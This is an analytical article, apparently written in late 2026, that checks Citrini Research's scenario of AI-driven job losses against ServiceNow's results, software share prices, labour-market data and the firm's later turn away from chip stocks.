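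Suppose a vendor has contracts worth $120 a year, $20 of which it added in the past year. If it adds 23% more this year than last, it gains $24.60 and its contracts grow by 20.5%; if it adds only 14% more, it gains $22.80 and they grow by 19%. The slowdown in the note would take about 1.5 percentage points off total growth. ServiceNow forecast a drop of two points, so on this rough comparison the real slowdown was at least as bad as the imagined one, although the headline numbers look much better.

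ServiceNow's chief financial officer, Gina Mastantuono, explained the figures by saying that some customers had renewed in the third quarter instead of the fourth. Early renewals raise cRPO because a contract with three months left contributes only three months of revenue until the customer renews it. But a renewal signed in September still counts in December, so early renewals can explain why the third quarter looked so strong but are a poor explanation for growth of only 18.5% in the fourth.

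Mastantuono's other reason was that ServiceNow at first records some of its help with large AI projects as professional services, which she estimated would take half a percentage point off fourth-quarter subscription revenue growth. She also called cRPO "a very nuanced accounting metric" that didn't capture all the momentum in the business. That may be true, but investors use it for an early view of next year's sales, and she agreed that it was a good indicator of those.

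Moadel also cites a disappointing fourth-quarter revenue forecast of $4.25–4.26 billion, when analysts expected $4.36 billion. This seems to compare subscription revenue with total revenue, because Phillips gives almost the same range for subscriptions alone. ServiceNow also sells services, which brought in $118 million in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *ServiceNow(NOW.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese translation of the company's call with investors. Adding a similar amount gives a total of about $4.37 billion, in line with what analysts expected, so slower contract growth was probably the main reason for the fall.

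ServiceNow's adjusted earnings were $1.00 a share, two cents below expectations. Its operating margin fell from 17% to 9.5%, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *ServiceNow Q3 2026* (2026) attributes to the cost of acquisitions. By 17 November the shares were down 38% from their price before the results, a loss of about $59 billion in market value.

Citrini Research deserves some credit for this forecast. It named ServiceNow, which most investors thought was safe, and the share price fell even further than in the note's scenario. The month was easy to get right because ServiceNow reports its third quarter every autumn. The cause is harder to judge, because the note's slowdown starts with job cuts at ServiceNow's customers and the company's results contain no evidence of them.

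### Good renewal figures can hide lost seats

ServiceNow's reported subscription growth barely slowed during a year of fear about AI, from 21.5% in the third quarter of 2025 to 21% a year later. The company has bought several businesses, including the security firms Armis and Veza, so growth in its existing products was probably somewhat lower. By ServiceNow's measure, customers renewed 98% of the contracts due for renewal in the third quarter of 2026, and the average contract was getting longer. The number of customers paying more than $5 million a year had risen by about 23% to 680.

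Longer contracts are good evidence against a sudden collapse. A customer that expected to replace ServiceNow with its own AI-written program within a year would be unlikely to sign a longer contract without a large discount. The renewal rate is weaker evidence about the number of seats, because a customer that renews for 850 seats instead of 1,000 can still count as a renewal.

Multi-year contracts also delay the damage. Suppose a vendor's contracts last three years and a third of them come up for renewal each year. If every renewing customer cut its spending by 15%, as customers do in the note, revenue from existing customers would fall by only 5% in the first year. A vendor whose new business added 20% to revenue would still report growth of about 15%. The full loss would take three years to appear, and the fear that moved share prices in February was about years beyond that.

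Seat numbers would be a more direct test. Ehsan advises investors to look for them, and for net revenue retention, which measures whether existing customers spend more or less than a year earlier. A vendor with a 98% renewal rate could still have falling net revenue retention if its customers renewed for fewer seats.

Bill McDermott, ServiceNow's chief executive, told investors that the company was moving towards charging customers for what they use. A vendor that charges this way still gets paid when an AI agent replaces an employee who had a paid seat. 金融界 reports that customers' use of ServiceNow's AI agents so far in 2026 rose more than thirteenfold from the same period of 2025, and that third-quarter net new contract value from AI products rose 65% from a year earlier. ServiceNow expected AI products to bring in at least $1.7 billion a year by the end of 2026, equal to about 11% of its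 subscription revenue.

This makes the company's revenue less dependent on its customers' headcount, but also less predictable. A customer that pays by use can cut its spending in any month, and the price of a task may fall as AI gets cheaper. Analysts also doubted that the AI deals would turn into lasting subscriptions, according to Moadel.

McDermott disputed the idea that customers would build their own software. He said that more than 125 chief executives at a company event had agreed that AI projects carried a growing risk of failure and disorder, which he called "vibe slop". His company sells tools for controlling such projects, so he has an interest in this conclusion. But he also described customers replacing older sales systems with ServiceNow's, which fits another of the note's forecasts, that large vendors would fight one another for customers once AI made it easy to copy features.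 One vendor's strong growth may therefore come at another's expense.

### Salesforce, Workday and IBM

Salesforce is the company most exposed to that kind of competition, because sales systems are its main business. Its revenue grew by 9% in the quarter to October 2025, according to Salesforce (2025), and by 12% in the following quarter, which it reported in the week of the note. Its purchase of Informatica probably explains much of the increase. Its cRPO was growing by 11% in October 2025, about half ServiceNow's rate. Salesforce was growing slowly, but the figures showed no sign that customers were leaving.

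As in February, investors treated news from one software company, this time ServiceNow's forecast, as a warning about the whole industry. On the morning of 29 October, Salesforce was down 6% and Workday 5%. On 17 November, Salesforce lost a further 9.4% and Workday 5.8%, while the S&P 500 fund lost 1.1%. These falls don't measure how many seats Salesforce or Workday had lost.

IBM's shares fell 25% on 14 July, their largest one-day fall since 1987, according to a report linked in 每日经济新闻's *SERVICENOW股价大跌22%，创2016年以来最大盘中跌幅* (2026), a Chinese news item about ServiceNow. That was nearly twice the 13.1% loss that followed Anthropic's post about COBOL. The fall in the share price can't establish that IBM's customers had begun to abandon their mainframes. The company's mainframe sales would be a much better guide.

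### The note's forecasts for late 2026

Citrini Research gave several figures for the last months of 2026, when the boom in its scenario is ending and the labour market is starting to weaken.

| Forecast | What happened | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 near 8,000 in October | About 7,800 in mid-October | Close |
| Nasdaq above 30,000 by October | Nasdaq 100 at about 30,500 in mid-October | Right, if the note means the Nasdaq 100 |
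| Record spending on AI infrastructure | Cloud companies' yearly rate approaches $1 trillion | Right |
| ServiceNow's shares fall 18% after its results | They fell 26.9% | Right about the fall, unproven about the cause |
| Job openings below 5.5 million | Hiring had stalled by November | Right direction, but stalled hiring doesn't confirm the number |
| About 1.7 unemployed people per job opening | Unemployment was 4.0% in November | Almost certainly wrong |
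| Ten-year yield begins falling from 4.3% | Investors were still planning for high yields in early November | No sign of it by then |
| Real wages fall for most of the year | Citrini Research itself cited better wages in November | Doubtful |

The note's forecasts about the boom did better than its forecasts about workers, which isn't very surprising, because many people expected the boom. By late June, JPMorgan was forecasting that the S&P 500 would end the year at 7,800 and Capital Economics that it would reach 8,250, as Ma reported. In the note's scenario, the large cloud companies spend $150–200 billion a quarter on AI, and by November their actual spending was approaching $250 billion. The S&P 500 had dropped to about 7,400 by mid-November, roughly 5% below its mid-October level, but a fall of that size is common and is little evidence that a 38% crash will follow.

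The note's figures imply a noticeable rise in unemployment, although its narrator recalls that unemployment "did not blow out" in 2026. The note forecast 1.7 unemployed people per opening. With 5.5 million openings, that means 9.35 million unemployed people, or about 5.5% of a labour force of roughly 170 million. The unemployment rate fell instead, and at the actual rate of 4.0%, about 6.8 million people were unemployed. The ratio could then have reached 1.7 only if openings had fallen to about 4 million.

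The bond forecast can't be fully judged until around February 2027, when the ten-year yield would finish falling from 4.3% to 3.2% over about four months. In the scenario, bond investors are the first to see that weak consumer spending will hurt the economy. In reality, investors were more worried about inflation. The Federal Reserve left interest rates unchanged in late October, and 每日经济新闻 quotes Patrick Harker, a former president of the Philadelphia Fed, as expecting an increase in December. An increase would suggest that the Fed doesn't expect spending to collapse.

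Several of the note's forecasts can be checked in 2027. In its scenario, shopping agents spread early in the year, and by March the typical American uses 400,000 tokens a day (tokens are the pieces of words that AI models process), ten times as many as at the end of 2026. A recession is under way by the second quarter after two quarters of shrinking output, so output would have to start shrinking by the first quarter at the latest. Whether it does will be the first real test of the note's central argument. The wave of software defaults, the market crash and unemployment of 10.2% come later.

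### What happened to jobs in 2026

HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) reports a fall in payrolls and an unemployment rate of 4.0%. Employment was roughly flat, since the economy has more than 150 million jobs and a loss of 6,000 is far smaller than the survey's margin of error. Unemployment can stay low without job growth if few people are entering the labour force, but flat employment is still a problem for anyone who needs a first job or a new one.

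Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 job losses that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, an average of about 5,000 a month, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). A rise in unemployment from 4.0% to the note's 10.2% would mean about 10.5 million more people out of work. The layoffs counted so far are about 2% of that, and many of those laid off have presumably found other jobs.

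The count could be too high or too low. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, since investors rewarded Block for doing something similar in February. But a company that uses AI to avoid replacing people who leave doesn't announce layoffs. The stalled hiring of late 2026 would fit this pattern, although high interest rates and uncertainty about tariffs can also make employers cautious.

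Goldman did see AI weighing on jobs in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry, the kind of white-collar work that disappears first in the note. The bank also estimated that construction employment linked to data centres was 319,000 jobs above its usual trend, so AI may have created more construction jobs than the number of office jobs companies say it has destroyed. But the construction jobs go to different people, often in different places, and depend on the building boom continuing.

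### The AI arrived, but the slump didn't

Citrini Research assumed that AI would keep getting better and cheaper, and developments in 2026 have supported this. The firm saw this in an experiment with Anthropic in which, according to 龙, a small team with no background in the field used Claude to design antibodies against scorpion venom. The model ran about 300 sub-agents (copies of itself working on parts of the task) and produced 211 candidates for laboratory testing in 64 hours, work that would normally have taken months. Seventeen of the candidates attached to their targets.

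Making and testing the molecules then took another 39 days. Van Geelen estimated that AI could shorten the time from designing a drug to trying it on patients by only about 20%, because cells in a dish don't grow any faster and laboratories are short of monkeys for safety tests. This shows how AI can be extremely capable at one step without transforming the industry. The note leaves out this kind of delay almost entirely.

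The delay should be shorter for office work, which doesn't require tests on cells or monkeys. ServiceNow says its AI specialist for simple IT problems resolves them 85% faster than a human agent, and more than 100 customers were using its AI specialists by October. But a company still has to connect such a system to its own records, decide what it may do and check its work. The company may also use the time saved to do more work rather than employ fewer people. Citadel Securities gave these reasons for slow adoption in February, and the labour figures for 2026 fit them well.

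The low unemployment rate doesn't rule out the later parts of the scenario. The narrator describes an economy that still looks healthy at the end of 2026, and better AI in 2027 could replace workers faster than anything so far. But the displacement spiral needs widespread layoffs as well as capable AI, and so far AI seems to be hurting employment in only a few occupations. So a reader can accept all of Citrini Research's claims about AI and still doubt its claims about the economy.

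### Citrini Research turns away from chip shares

Van Geelen has partly changed his mind. In February the firm owned Nvidia and several other companies that gain from AI spending. In the 21 October interview, he said he had sold much of his holding in chip companies and was betting against some of them. He still liked Nvidia and expected AI to become more useful, but he was unsure who would pay for all the computing power.

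Van Geelen argued that for the first three or four years of the AI boom, companies such as Meta and Microsoft paid for their data centres out of the cash they earned. A panic could lower the price of chip shares, but not chip sales, while those companies kept spending. By late 2026 almost all additional money came from selling shares or borrowing. If investors lose confidence now, they stop providing the money, the data centres don't get built, and chip sales fall. He calls this reflexivity, meaning that the mood of the market changes the facts it is supposed to reflect.

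This fits awkwardly with the note, in which AI spending survives a recession because companies pay for it by cutting staff, and the narrator finds no natural brake on the spiral. Van Geelen in effect described one in October. If a falling market can cut off the money for new data centres, the scenario's November 2027 crash should slow the AI that caused it. Customers could in principle keep funding the builders with the money they save on wages, but they would have to pay far more than they do now. Van Geelen thought AI companies needed about $1 trillion in yearly recurring revenue by the end of 2028 to justify what investors were paying for the infrastructure. In early November they had about a fifth of that.

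He also doubted that cheaper AI would sell in much larger quantities. He cited Anthropic's finding that when a task becomes 10% cheaper, people use AI for it only about 3% more, so total spending on the task falls. A company may even need less computing once its AI system works properly, because staff no longer have to keep correcting the results. He guessed that open models, which anyone can download and run, accounted for about 18% of new AI revenue, up from about 1% a year earlier. Even so, he expected white-collar work to provide most of the demand for AI over the next few years, a view still close to the note's.

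Citrini (2026) made the change official on 4 November, when it announced "the end of the trade (as we know it)" in *State of the Themes* and rebuilt its model portfolio. MarketWatch's *Research firm declares 'end of the AI trade as we know it'* (2026) describes the firm's main forecast as "peak capex growth", meaning that spending on data centres would keep rising for a while but at a slower rate. The firm also worried that a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, which began in the summer, had turned the best AI models into interchangeable products. Lower prices make it cheaper to replace people, which the note's spiral depends on, but they hurt investors in the companies that build AI.

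The new portfolio would do badly if the note's scenario came true. It includes banks and other financial companies, cinemas, and consumer businesses such as Victoria's Secret and the cosmetics maker e.l.f., all of which would suffer if well-paid people lost their jobs and stopped spending. The firm chose them because it saw a fairly strong economy, better wages and persistent inflation. It still argued that AI was hurting the software industry as a whole, but it added a category called "Boomer Software", subtitled "SaaS Survivors", so it apparently now expects some of the older vendors to survive.

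None of this amounts to a retraction. The note described an unlikely disaster, most of it a year or more away, and an investor who thinks a disaster has a one-in-eight chance can reasonably own shares that do well otherwise. *State of the Themes* opens with a review of markets since 2023 and doesn't mention the February scenario. Van Geelen and Shah discussed the note mostly in the days after it came out, and neither seems to have published a new estimate of the scenario's probability since.
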